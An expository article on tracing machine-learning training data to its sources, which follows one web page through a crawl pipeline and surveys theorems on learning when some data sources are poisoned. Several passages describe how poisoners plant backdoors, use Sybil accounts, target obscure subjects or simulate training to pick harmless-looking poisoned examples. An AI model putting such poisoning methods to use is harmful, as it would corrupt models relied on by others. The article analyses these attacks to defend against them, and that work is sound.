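# Tracing training data to its sources for security and audit, and the limits of treating it as one dataset

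## What it means to trace training data to its sources

A machine-learning model learns from examples, which may be web pages, labelled photographs, sensor readings, answers written by paid contractors, or text that another model generated. Training data provenance is the record of where each example came from and who supplied it. Tracing training data means following that record from an example in the training set back to its source. The source, or provider, is the party or channel that delivered the example, such as a website, a user account, a device, a contractor, or another model.

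One reason to record where training data came from is security. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may only want to make the model worse, or may want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. A developer who finds one poisoned page will want to remove everything else from the same contributor, which is hard to do if nobody recorded who that was. An audit (a check of the data and its terms of use by someone other than the people who did the work) needs the same records.

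Much of the theory of machine learning, and a good deal of practice, treats training data as one fixed set of examples, with no record of who supplied which. This single-dataset assumption has advantages, but it hides the many steps in how the data was handled. Those steps are easiest to see by following one page.

### One page, from the web to a training step

FineWeb is a collection of English web text that the company Hugging Face built from 96 snapshots of the web. It holds 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). The accompanying *FineWeb Datasheet* prints one record in full, a 69-token description of a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from allrecipes.co.uk.

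Common Crawl, a foundation that periodically copies large parts of the web, fetched the page on 15 October 2021 and stored it in an archive file. Such files follow *The WARC Format 1.0*, a standard from the IIPC, a consortium of national libraries and the Internet Archive. A full provenance record would need at least six fields, and the standard and the FineWeb row cover some better than others.

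| Field | Archive record (WARC 1.0) | FineWeb row for the recipe page |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Page address; server's IP address optional | Page address |
| Time | Capture time, mandatory | Capture time |
| Hash (a short fingerprint of the content) | Optional | None |
| Licence | No defined field | None for the page; one licence for the whole dataset |
| Transformation | A separate record type for converted copies | None in the row; one list of steps for the whole dataset |
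| Parent record | Optional link from a derived record | Identifier of the crawl record and path of its archive file |

The crawl is the first step that loses information about the source. The recipe text is in the first person, so some individual wrote it, but the record has only the site's address. Neither the standard nor the FineWeb row has a defined author field, though the standard permits extra fields, so a crawler could add one.

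Hugging Face's pipeline then screens web addresses, extracts the main text from the page's code, applies language and quality filters, and masks email and IP addresses. The row keeps the crawl identifier, which links the text back to the crawl, but the row doesn't record the edits to this page. Finding them would require fetching the archived original and rerunning the published code. Other pipelines remove more of the text. The *Olmo 3* (2025) pipeline deletes individual lines and paragraphs that contain too many digits or stock phrases such as "read more...". The pipeline in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) strips every web address out of the text, including any that credited the site a page had copied from. Metadata fields can also be empty, as the date column is in the rows displayed for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*, the educational subset of FineWeb.

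Deduplication does more damage to the link. Hugging Face uses MinHash, a method that gives similar documents similar signatures. It hashes every run of five words with 112 different functions, keeps the smallest value from each, and sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. For documents of similarity *s*, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. Suppose a second site had copied the crème brûlée text and changed its last words. The pipeline could keep either version, and the row has no field for the versions it discarded. If it kept the copy, the row would list the second site as the source, even if every field were accurate.

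Hugging Face also deduplicates each snapshot separately, so a page that Common Crawl fetched many times can appear many times. When the team tried keeping one document per address, they lost 71.5% of the tokens. Models trained on the remainder did worse, and the team abandoned the idea. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) instead computed each document's identifier as a hash of its text and removed repeats across 101 snapshots. Such an identifier finds identical text wherever it appears, so it cannot distinguish two providers who posted the same words.

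Some developers have a language model edit or regenerate documents before training. According to an appendix to *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on a model for industrial procurement, its metadata do not show whether a rewritten record replaced its original in the training data or was added alongside it. The appendix names the rewriting model, Qwen3-Max, but not the revision used.

The last steps are mixing the datasets and batching the documents. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a small language model on four public datasets, with FineWeb-Edu supplying 13.3% of the mix. They used only FineWeb-Edu documents with an educational score of at least 3 out of 5. A short note about a dessert may well have scored lower, so the rest of this account follows any FineWeb page that passed. The training program picks a dataset at random in fixed proportions, takes that dataset's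 next document, joins the chosen documents end to end with separators, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. At the average document length, about three documents share a window. The model's context crosses the boundaries between them, so its predictions on one provider's text can depend on another's. In the main phase of training, each update to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, uses 1,152 windows, or roughly 3,500 documents.

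With a conventional data loader, the order of the batches depends on the number of processors, so finding out later which documents shared a window requires knowing the original machine layout. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this by deriving the whole order from one seed number, 42, and the list of data files, which lets anyone with the published data rebuild any window.

### Supply, use and effect

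Definitions of data provenance vary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines it broadly, as the record of a dataset's origins, history and transformations. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses "provenance" only for origin and creation, and "lineage" for the transformations that follow. The narrower usage is better for security work, because a false origin and an unrecorded edit need different remedies. The recipe row has decent provenance, at least down to the site, but little lineage.

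People often confuse three questions about a training example: who supplied it, whether it was used, and whether it affected the model. Records from the time of collection are evidence of who supplied it, and records of the training run are evidence of whether it was used. An example affected the model if the model would have behaved differently without it. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate, from the model, which examples influenced a given output.

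Outsiders can check unusually well which data was used to train Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues released the data, the code and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps, so an outsider can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. The release adds nothing to what the four upstream datasets record about who supplied the data. Knowing which data was used also doesn't establish which data affected the model. After two batches produced abnormally large gradients (the signals that say how to adjust the weights), the training program skipped ten updates. The documents for those ten steps, roughly 35,000 if they were of average length, count towards the 400 billion tokens used in the run, even though they produced no update to the model.

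Confusing the source of training data with its effect on a model is a harder mistake to spot. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to tag an answer with the name of the dataset behind it when the prompt contains a special marker, which makes the mechanism a benign backdoor. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the tags matched the dataset of the test question 95.9% of the time, averaged over five datasets. But a much smaller external classifier reached 98.0% without any tags in the main model. A high score is therefore possible from the topic and style of the text alone, so it shows that an answer resembles a dataset without showing that the dataset caused it. Hohensinner and colleagues similarly object that when a system searches for supporting documents after a model has answered, the documents it finds may justify the answer without having produced it.

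### Older work on provenance

Database researchers drew a similar distinction well before web-scale training. In *Why and Where* (2001), Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan separated where-provenance, the location from which a query copied a value, from why-provenance, the source records that explain why a result appears in the output. Software can work out both because a database query is an explicit expression. Each training update combines the effects of thousands of documents, and there is no comparable expression for tracing an answer back to a page.

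In 2009, Ragib Hasan, Radu Sion and Marianne Winslett proposed a way to detect forged document histories. Everyone who changes a document would add an entry to its history, with cryptographic checks tying each entry to the earlier ones, so that nobody could alter past entries undetected. Tamper-evident logs of training data use the same idea.

Such schemes need two tools, the first of which is the hash. With a good hash function, changing one character of a file changes its hash, so a matching hash can show that a page is the same one an auditor saw last year. For the same reason, the hash of an archived page will not match the hash of the text extracted from it, so each transformation needs a new hash and a link to the old one. The xxHash function used in Essential-Web's identifiers is built for speed and offers little protection against someone who deliberately constructs two texts with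 the same hash.

The second tool is the digital signature. A provider computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A valid signature does not establish that the content is true or that the signer had any right to it.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance records. It describes entities (a page, a dataset), activities (a crawl, a filtering run) and the agents responsible for them. In *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) use it to log training runs, with relations such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" linking files to the runs that read or wrote them. They also explain that developers seldom keep such records because they are bulky, adding the software takes work, and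 the benefit, if any, comes later. PROV standardises the form of claims about origin but cannot show whether they are true, so cryptographic tools are needed alongside it.

### Two formal pictures of training data

*Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, presents a standard textbook form of the single-dataset assumption. The learner receives a training set *S* = ((*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ)), where each *x* is an object and each *y* is its label. The *m* examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution *D*. According to a footnote, *S* is actually a sequence, since the same example may appear twice. The notation does not record who provided each example.

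The convenience of this shows in how quickly a guarantee follows. Let the learner choose among a finite number |*H*| of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and let it pick any rule that fits all the examples. Take a bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction *ε* of cases:

- It fits one random example with probability at most 1 − *ε*.
- Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and it fits all *m* with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is no more than *e*^(−*εm*).
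- Summing over all the candidates, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |*H*|*e*^(−*εm*).

That chance stays below *δ* if the number of examples, *m*, is at least ln(|*H*|/*δ*)/*ε*. With 1,000 candidate rules, an error tolerance of 5% and a failure chance of 1%, 231 examples are enough, regardless of who supplied them.

The argument multiplies the probabilities that a rule fits each example, which requires the examples to be independent. A rule with 5% error would fit 231 independent draws with a probability of about seven in a million. If a single provider had sent the same page 231 times, the rule would fit the whole collection with probability 95%. The examples can come from different sites, since *D* may itself be a mixture of many sites. But the assumption fails if examples are copied, or if an attacker picks examples after looking at everyone else's.

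In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) model training data as *N* groups of *m* examples each, one group per source, and the learner knows which source each example came from. The model is still a simplification, since all groups have the same size and all honest sources draw from the same distribution *D*. An adversary may replace the entire contents of some groups, and *α* is the fraction of sources it controls, whereas in older single-dataset models *α* is a fraction of examples.

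The same percentage can describe different attacks. If ten sources each supply 1,000 examples, an attacker who controls 10% of the sources can alter every example from one source but none from the other nine. An attacker who controls 10% of the examples may instead alter 100 from each source. Both attacks leave 1,000 bad examples among 10,000, and a learner that sees only the pooled data cannot recover which examples came from which source. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that keeping the examples grouped by source changes which guarantees are possible.

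### Where to cut a source

Tracing a document to its source requires deciding what counts as one source. For the recipe page, it could be the person who wrote the note, the domain allrecipes.co.uk, or the organisation that runs the site. In Open-1B's mixing program, it would be "FineWeb-Edu", a label that covers 59.5 million documents. A rewritten document in *IndustryLLM* has at least two possible sources, the original provider and the model that rewrote it.

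Mo and colleagues tag whole datasets, arguing that tagging every example would take too many resources and that developers in practice remove or reweight datasets rather than single items. This suits cases where a model's unwanted behaviour comes from one identifiable dataset. It doesn't help against a poisoner who plants a few pages in a large crawl, because the crawl's tag also covers millions of harmless pages.

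If each account counts as a source, one attacker can open a thousand accounts and appear to be a thousand providers, which is known as a Sybil attack. Domains are somewhat harder to create in bulk than accounts, and organisations are harder still, but counting by domain treats a platform with millions of independent writers as a single source. An attacker's share of the sources in the same data can range from negligible to a majority, depending on how a source is defined.

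## What can be proved about learning from one pooled dataset and from many separate sources

Suppose a developer has decided what counts as one source and knows which source supplied each example. Keeping those labels takes storage and effort, but learning theory shows fairly clearly that they help a learner do much more than it could with pooled data, provided that several assumptions hold. Real training data often break those assumptions.

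The oldest results concern a single dataset in which an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction *α* of the examples. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Michael Kearns and Ming Li (1993) studied an attacker who can replace only randomly selected examples, each selected with probability *α*. They showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below *α*/(1 − *α*). *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), considers a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to change. Against that attacker, no learner can get its error below 2*α* with probability above one half. If *α* is 10%, the two limits are about 11% and 20%. Neither limit depends on the size of the dataset, as Konstantinov and colleagues point out.

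A short argument shows where both numbers come from. Suppose two candidate rules agree everywhere except on one kind of input, which appears with probability *p*. To hide which rule is right, the attacker needs wrong labels on that input to be as common as right ones. An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt flips the labels on half of them, which is *p*/2 of the dataset, so a budget of *α* is enough when *p* = 2*α*. An attacker who cannot choose has to match all the honest examples of that input, which make up (1 − *α*)*p* of the data, and a budget of *α* does this when *p* = *α*/(1 − *α*). In both cases the learner sees an even split and has to guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of *p*. Collecting more data does not help, because it adds equally to both sides of the split.

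### An attacker who controls whole sources

Konstantinov and colleagues asked whether the same limits apply when the corrupted data comes from particular sources. The attacker controls a fraction *α* of the *N* sources, each of which supplies *m* examples. The attacker knows all the data, the honest distribution *D* and the learning algorithm.

The model has two versions of this attacker. A fixed-set adversary controls certain sources from the start, like a hacker who has broken into two particular companies. A flexible-set adversary looks at the data from every source before choosing which ones to corrupt, up to a set limit. It is stronger because it can do damage just by removing the most informative honest sources.

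The first theorem of the paper is that learning succeeds against both attackers if fewer than half of the sources are corrupted. "Succeeds" has the usual meaning in PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. For any tolerance and any failure probability, there is a number of examples per source that brings the learner within that tolerance of the best available rule. The theorem needs one condition on the set of candidate rules, called uniform convergence: with enough honest examples, every rule's error rate on the sample must be close to its true error rate, for all the rules at once. Write *s*(*n*) for the largest gap that *n* honest examples are likely to leave. If *k* sources are honest, the learner's excess error (its error minus that of the best rule) is at most

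2*s*(*km*) + 6*α* · *s*(*m*)

with high probability. Both terms go to zero as *m* grows, even if *N* stays at ten.

The proof is constructive. The learner works as follows:

1. For each pair of sources, find the rule whose error rates on the two sources differ most. The size of that difference is the discrepancy distance, *d*(*S*ᵢ, *S*ⱼ) = max over *h* of |*R*ᵢ(*h*) − *R*ⱼ(*h*)|, where *R*ᵢ(*h*) is the fraction of source *i*'s examples that rule *h* gets wrong.
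2. Treat two sources as close if their distance is at most 2*s*(*m*).
3. Trust a source if it is close to at least half of the other sources.
4. Pool the trusted sources and choose the rule with the lowest error on them.

Every honest source is likely to give every rule an error rate within *s*(*m*) of the truth, so any two honest sources are within 2*s*(*m*) of each other. Since the honest sources are a majority, they all pass. A corrupted source can pass only if it is within 2*s*(*m*) of at least one honest source, because the corrupted sources alone are too few for it to pass. Its error rates are therefore within 3*s*(*m*) of the truth. Corrupted sources make up at most a fraction *α* of the trusted pool, so they shift the pool's error rates by at most 3*α* · *s*(*m*). Choosing the rule with the lowest measured error can double this shift, which produces the 6 in the bound.

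The learner doesn't need *α* as an input, and if nobody is cheating, using it doesn't slow the rate at which error falls. A malicious provider can still pass, because the learner accepts sources whose data would do little harm to average error.

The theorem does not rule out backdoors. It bounds the error on *D*, and honest data almost never contain the trigger, so a model could respond to the trigger and still satisfy the bound. The filter may also miss the planted examples. If a corrupted source alters 100 of its 10,000 examples, each rule's error rate on that source changes by at most 0.01, and the source would normally still pass the filter.

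### What merging the sources gives up

The paper's second theorem shows that the positive result is not explained just by restricting the attacker, who must now leave most sources alone. It keeps the weaker, fixed-set adversary but has the learner merge all the sources before training. For some distribution on which a perfect rule exists, the merged learner's error then exceeds *α*/(8(1 − *α*)) with probability above 1/20. This holds for every learner that ignores the source labels, including those designed to resist corrupted examples, and for any amount of data. Apart from the factor of 8, the bound matches Kearns and Li's limit.

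With ten sources of 10,000 examples each, two of them corrupted, *α* is 20% and the limit is 0.2/6.4, or about 0.031. The proof uses a distribution with two inputs, one common and one rare, and two candidate rules that label the rare one differently. The rare input has probability 12.5% here, so the eight honest sources contain about 10,000 correctly labelled copies of it. The two corrupted sources hold 20,000 examples. The attacker uses half of them for wrongly labelled copies of the rare input and the rest for correct examples of the common one. The pooled data then contains about 10,000 copies of the rare input with each label, and the attacker can make the two counts exactly equal.

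The merged learner cannot distinguish which half is honest. For at least one of the two possible labellings, it gets the rare input wrong about half the time or more, and its error is then 12.5%. The stated probability of 1/20 also has to cover very small datasets, where the honest sources might by chance contain too many rare inputs for the attacker to match. That hardly ever happens with 10,000 examples per source.

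A learner given the same data grouped by source would detect this attack. If the attacker spreads its wrong labels evenly over its two sources, the correct rule makes no errors on any honest source and misclassifies half the examples in each corrupted one. That gap is far above the filter's threshold.

### How large the advantage is

For many common classes of rules, *s*(*n*) shrinks like 1/√*n*. The bound for the source-aware learner then becomes

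1/√(*km*) + *α*/√*m*

against the fixed-set adversary, with constants and logarithms dropped. The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest data together. The second is the rate for a single source, scaled down by the attacker's share. In the ten-source example the sum is 0.0035 + 0.0020, or about 0.0055. One honest party training alone on its own 10,000 examples gets 0.01. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that, for reasonably small *α*, an honest party does better by sharing data, even with some malicious partners.

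These figures leave out the constants in the paper's full bound, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.031 for merging, which includes its constants. The table below includes the full bound's constants, for a failure probability of 5%. It leaves out the terms that depend on how rich the class of rules is, so the true bounds are somewhat higher.

| Training data, 10,000 examples per source | Rate without constants or logarithms | Bound with constants, richness terms left out |
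|---|---|---|
| One honest source alone | 0.0100 | 0.089 |
| Ten sources, none corrupted | 0.0032 | 0.028 |
| Ten sources, two corrupted, fixed in advance | 0.0055 | 0.097 |
| Ten sources, two corrupted, chosen after seeing the data | 0.0102 | 0.109 |

With constants included, the source-aware bound is 0.097, about three times the floor of 0.031 for merged data. So at this size, the theorems don't prove that the source-aware learner beats the merged one in the worst case. They do prove it once each source has roughly 97,000 examples or more, because the source-aware bound keeps falling as *m* grows while the floor for merged data stays the same.

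The case for cooperation also weakens. With two corrupted sources out of ten, the bound is slightly worse than for training alone, whereas with one it is 0.063, which is better. These are upper bounds, and the filter may well do better in practice, but the proof supports sharing only when fairly few partners are malicious.

The column without constants makes the last row look worse than it is. Its rate there has the fourth root of *α* in place of *α*, which Konstantinov and colleagues believe is an artefact of their proof. With ten sources, there are only 45 ways to choose the two to corrupt, and with constants included, the flexible-set adversary makes the bound only slightly worse.

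### More sources do not replace more examples per source

A web crawl can add sources much more easily than it can get each source to write more, but the third theorem in Konstantinov and colleagues' paper shows that adding sources has limited value. However the learner uses the source labels, some distribution and some fixed-set adversary will give it an error above *α*/(8*m*) with probability above 1/20, where *α* is the fraction of sources the adversary controls and *m* is the number of samples from each source. For a fixed *α* and *m*, adding sources doesn't lower this bound.

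In the proof, the disputed input is so rare that only a few sources contain it, usually no more than the number of sources the attacker controls. The attacker copies each honest source that contains the input and flips only the disputed label. The learner then has equal evidence for both labels and cannot tell which sources are honest.

For *α* = 20% and 10,000 examples per source, this floor is 0.0000025, which is too small to notice. With ten examples per source it is 0.0025, and with one example per source it is 0.025, no matter how many sources there are. This holds only if the attacker's share stays constant. If the attacker controls only two sources, adding honest ones shrinks *α*, and the ordinary rates apply again.

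The first and third theorems leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. The upper bound has a term in *α*/√*m*, and the lower bound has one in *α*/*m*. In the ten-source example, these terms are 0.002 and 0.0000025.

Research on distributed training suggests that the larger term is sometimes unavoidable. In this setting, many machines compute gradients and send them to a server that combines them, and a "Byzantine" machine may send anything. Konstantinov and colleagues compare their result with two 2018 papers, one by Dong Yin and colleagues on gradient descent and one by Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li on stochastic gradient descent. Both papers give algorithms with the rate 1/√(*km*) + *α*/√*m* + 1/*m* when fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine. The extra 1/*m* would add only 0.0001 in the ten-source example, and Yin and colleagues can remove it if they know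 an upper limit on *α*. They also prove that no method can avoid an error of order *α*/√*m* for the basic task of estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution.

The rates are similar, but the results serve different purposes. The Byzantine algorithms are practical and run during training, but their analysis needs assumptions such as a convex or smooth objective. Konstantinov and colleagues need no such assumptions, but they ignore how much computation is needed. The Byzantine results also protect against bad providers only if each machine holds one provider's data. If a developer shuffles a crawl before spreading it over the machines, a poisoner's pages can land on all of them, and the algorithm can't exclude those pages by outvoting a minority of bad machines.

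### Untrusted batches

A separate line of work reaches much the same conclusion for the simpler task of estimating how often each of a finite set of symbols occurs. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the problem with the example of a phone keyboard company that wants to learn which word people mean when they make a given typing error. Each user supplies too little data to learn from alone, users differ a little, and some may be trying to embarrass the company, much as pranksters once made George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

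In Qiao and Valiant's model, each user sends a batch of *m* samples. An attacker can put anything in a fraction *α* of the batches after seeing the honest ones. Each honest batch comes from a distribution within a distance *η* of the target distribution, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all symbols. Their algorithm has an error of order *η* + *α*/√*m*, and they prove that no algorithm can reliably get an error below 2*η* + *α*/√(2*m*), even with infinitely many batches.

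For the same share of corrupted users, batches of 10,000 samples allow an error 100 times smaller than batches of one. Suppose each user reports one flip of a fair coin. An attacker who controls 10% of the users can report heads every time and make the coin appear to land heads 55% of the time, and no single report looks odd. If each user instead reports 10,000 flips, nearly all honest users will report between 49% and 51% heads. The attacker can send batches that are all heads, which are easy to throw out, or batches that look honest, which move the average by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In general, a difference between two distributions that is barely visible in one sample grows by a factor of about √*m* when one compares whole batches of *m* samples, while the attacker still controls only a fraction *α* of the batches.

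The advantage of separate sources disappears when each source contributes only one sample (*m* = 1). Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that the problem is then ordinary robust estimation from a single dataset, where an error proportional to *α* is unavoidable. Under these theorems, data from a million users who contribute one sentence each is no better than pooled data, even if the developer has a perfect record of who wrote each sentence.

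The first algorithms were too slow to use. The main one in Qiao and Valiant's paper estimates the probability of every possible subset of symbols, so its running time doubles with each additional symbol. Its guarantee also requires that fewer than one batch in 900 be corrupted. Chen and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms with slightly larger error. In *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2019) independently proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of about √log(1/*α*) of the best possible error with up to 40% of batches corrupted.

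Unlike the discrepancy filter, Jain and Orlitsky's method works with batches too small to judge one by one. An honest batch of 100 samples from a uniform distribution over 10,000 symbols misses at least 99% of the symbols, so its empirical distribution is far from the true one. Jain and Orlitsky instead take sets of symbols and, for each set, compare the fraction of each batch's samples that fall in the set with the median fraction over all the batches. A batch close to the median scores zero, and any other batch scores the square of its distance from the median. If the total score for some set is too high, the algorithm deletes batches at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total is acceptable. Each deleted batch is corrupted with probability at least 95%.

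In simulations with up to 49% of batches corrupted, the algorithm ran in under a second and did almost as well as one given a list of the corrupted batches. The proven guarantee is much weaker. Its error bound has a constant factor of 100, so with 10% of batches corrupted, the bound falls below 0.1, the error floor for single samples, only when each batch has more than about 23,000 samples.

*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the same idea from counting symbols to continuous data and classification, for any class of rules with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a class is). For estimating probabilities, the number of batches needed grows in proportion to that dimension. With enough batches, the remaining error is again about *α*/√*m*, apart from a logarithmic factor. Adding users removes the ordinary sampling noise, but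 the error caused by the attacker shrinks only when each user supplies more data. The general method isn't computationally efficient, though there is a fast version for rules made of intervals on a line.

### When honest sources differ

Konstantinov and colleagues assume that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, but a recipe site and a legal database don't. The filter's threshold shrinks as *m* grows, because more data should bring honest sources closer together. In the ten-source example, leaving out the richness terms, the threshold is about 0.11 at 10,000 examples per source and 0.011 at a million. Honest sources that differ by 0.02 would pass at the smaller size but could all fail at the larger one, which would make the filter useless. A developer could loosen the threshold to allow for such differences, but then an attacker's source could differ by as much and still pass.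 The allowed difference plays the role of *η* in Qiao and Valiant's lower bound, and no amount of data reduces it.

If honest sources can differ without limit, a single corrupted source can make it impossible to find one classifier that works for all the honest ones, even with unlimited data. Qiao (2018) proves this in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, where each user may have a different distribution of inputs but a single correct rule labels all the inputs. The proof needs only two users who alone supply a certain input. One labels it 1 and the other labels it 0, so one of them is lying, but no one else's data can show which.

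This result depends on the malicious user, since differences among users are not enough to produce it. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) show in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* that *n* honest users with different distributions can all be served by a single classifier, using only about ln *n* times the data needed for one user. For 100 users that is a factor of 4.6, before constants.

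Qiao avoids this problem by choosing a classifier for each user. His algorithm looks for a classifier that perfectly fits the data of at least 90% of the users, tests it on fresh data from each user, and assigns it to those for whom it works well. It repeats this with the remaining users until liars could make up more than a tenth of them, and then learns a classifier for each one separately. With *n* users, at most *b* of them liars, the algorithm needs about *b* + ln *n* times as much data as learning for one user, provided that *n* is not much larger than the VC dimension. For 100 users and five liars, this is about 10 times as much, compared with 100 times if everyone learns alone. The amount of data must grow with *b* because each liar can imitate an honest user with unusual data, so the learner has to treat each of them as possibly honest.

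This helps a company that can ship a different speech recogniser to each customer. A developer who trains one language model for everybody is in the situation that Qiao proves hopeless, at least for subjects that only a couple of sources cover. When many honest sources cover the same subject, his example no longer works and the majority can outvote a dishonest source, so an attacker would do better to target obscure subjects.

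*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) gives a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve by controlling some of the sources of training data. Several parties take turns supplying examples, from the same or different distributions, and any fixed procedure turns the examples into a model. The attacker wants some bad outcome, such as a model that misclassifies one particular input. If that outcome has probability *μ* without an attack, an attacker who controls a fraction *α* of the parties can raise the probability to at least *μ*^(1−*α*), averaged over which parties it controls. With two parties out of ten, a 5% chance of failure rises to at least 9.1%.

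The attack uses no false labels if the honest data have none. When a corrupted party's turn comes, the attacker simulates the rest of the process, including the training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker submits the first example from it, and otherwise tries again. Every example it submits is one that the honest party could have produced, so auditing examples one at a time is no defence. The attack is less practical than "polynomial time" suggests, because each attempt requires a complete simulated training run and the attacker must be able to sample from the honest parties' data.

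An even subtler attacker may change only a tenth of the data that each of its two corrupted parties sends. The exponent then becomes 1 − 0.02, and the chance of failure rises only from 5% to 5.3%.

This attack works against any learner, including one that uses source labels, but it does not contradict the first theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues. They attribute the difference to the assumption that sources have different distributions, but the two results are compatible even when the distributions are all the same, because the attack amplifies an existing chance of failure. If a learner fails once in a million runs, corrupting two of ten parties is only guaranteed to raise that rate to about 16 in a million, and a learner that never fails has no chance of failure to amplify. The source-aware learner has a small chance of a large error, and that chance can stay small after such an attack.

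### Labels, majorities and the cost of computing

All the positive results assume that the learner knows, without error, which examples came from the same source, so an attacker who can forge that information can break their guarantees. In the ten-source example, two accounts are corrupted and eight are honest. If the attacker opens six more accounts, a small Sybil attack, it controls half of the sixteen, and the theorem no longer applies. Copying causes a less obvious problem, because the proofs also assume that honest sources draw their examples independently. If five sites republish the same agency's articles, the filter counts them as five sources that agree, so one corrupted agency could count as five sources.

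The requirement for an honest majority cannot be relaxed while the sources are anonymous. Qiao and Valiant explain that an attacker with half of the batches can invent a second distribution and support it exactly as well as honest users support the real one. They mention two remedies from earlier work. The learner can return a short list of answers, one of which is right, or use a small amount of verified data.

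A fuller provenance record could help with the second remedy more than the theorems suggest. The labels in these proofs only group the examples and give no names, history or reason to trust one group over another. A developer who knows that one source is a national library, and has grounds to trust it, could use it to break the tie. An earlier method by Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) relies on a trusted subset in this way.

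The least realistic assumption is that computing time doesn't matter. For each pair of sources, the discrepancy filter has to find the rule whose error rates on the two sources differ most. For two-class problems, this is equivalent to training on one source combined with the other source with its labels flipped, then repeating with the roles swapped. Ten sources make 45 pairs and 90 training runs, which is feasible for a small model. A thousand sources would need about a million runs. Qiao's algorithm needs even more computation because it searches through subsets of users. He conjectures that no efficient algorithm can reduce the amount of data needed by a comparable amount once the number of liars grows with the number of users. His evidence is that finding a large group of users whose data agree is as hard as finding a large clique in a graph (a set of points that are all connected to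 each other), which is a well-known hard problem. This is stronger evidence against his own approach than against every possible algorithm.

Even with unlimited computing, the filter would not work as stated for a large neural network, because such networks can often fit arbitrary labels. If a class of rules can do this, then for any two sources A and B with no shared examples, it includes a rule that is right about everything in A and wrong about everything in B. The discrepancy between A and B is then 1, the largest possible value, whether or not the sources are honest, so the distances can't be used to tell who is cheating. The threshold is also uninformative, because uniform convergence fails for such a class.

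## Guarantees that count examples, and what happens when one provider supplies many

Some guarantees, unlike the discrepancy filter's, apply to large neural networks. Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the resulting model. Voting among separately trained models ensures that a small number of poisoned examples cannot change an answer. Sharded retraining removes an example's influence on a model after the provider withdraws the example. In their usual form, all three treat the training data as one dataset and measure changes to it by the number of examples. The guarantee is much weaker, and sometimes absent, for a provider who supplied hundreds of examples.

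### Differential privacy for one example and for a thousand

Differential privacy compares training runs on neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that are identical except that one has a single extra example. A randomised training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any neighbours *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

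If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.01, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1%. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from the model about whether that example was in the data. The same limit restricts a poisoner, because one possible outcome is a model that misclassifies an input the poisoner chose.

The guarantee extends to *k* examples by adding them one at a time. Each addition multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most *e*^*ε*, so all *k* together multiply it by at most *e*^(*kε*). A guarantee of *ε* for one example becomes *kε* for a provider with *k* examples. *Make Up Your Mind* (2016) credits this group-privacy rule to a 2006 paper by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. For an observer who starts with even odds that the provider's data was used, the last column of the table gives the highest confidence that seeing the model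 could justify.

| Examples from one provider | *ε* for the provider | Largest change in any probability | Observer's highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | × 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | × 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1 | × 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | × 22,026 | 99.995% |

The guarantee is practically worthless when one provider supplies 1,000 examples. It also does little against poisoning, because an attacker who supplies that many could raise the chance of a failure from one in a million to as much as 2.2%.

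This loss reflects a real leak of information, not just a loose bound in the proof. Suppose a developer publishes the number of examples in a dataset after adding noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 100. One example changes the count by 1, which gives *ε* = 0.01, and the noise hides the change. A provider with 1,000 examples changes the count by 1,000, ten times the typical noise, so anyone who knows roughly how large the rest of the dataset is can tell whether that provider's examples are included.

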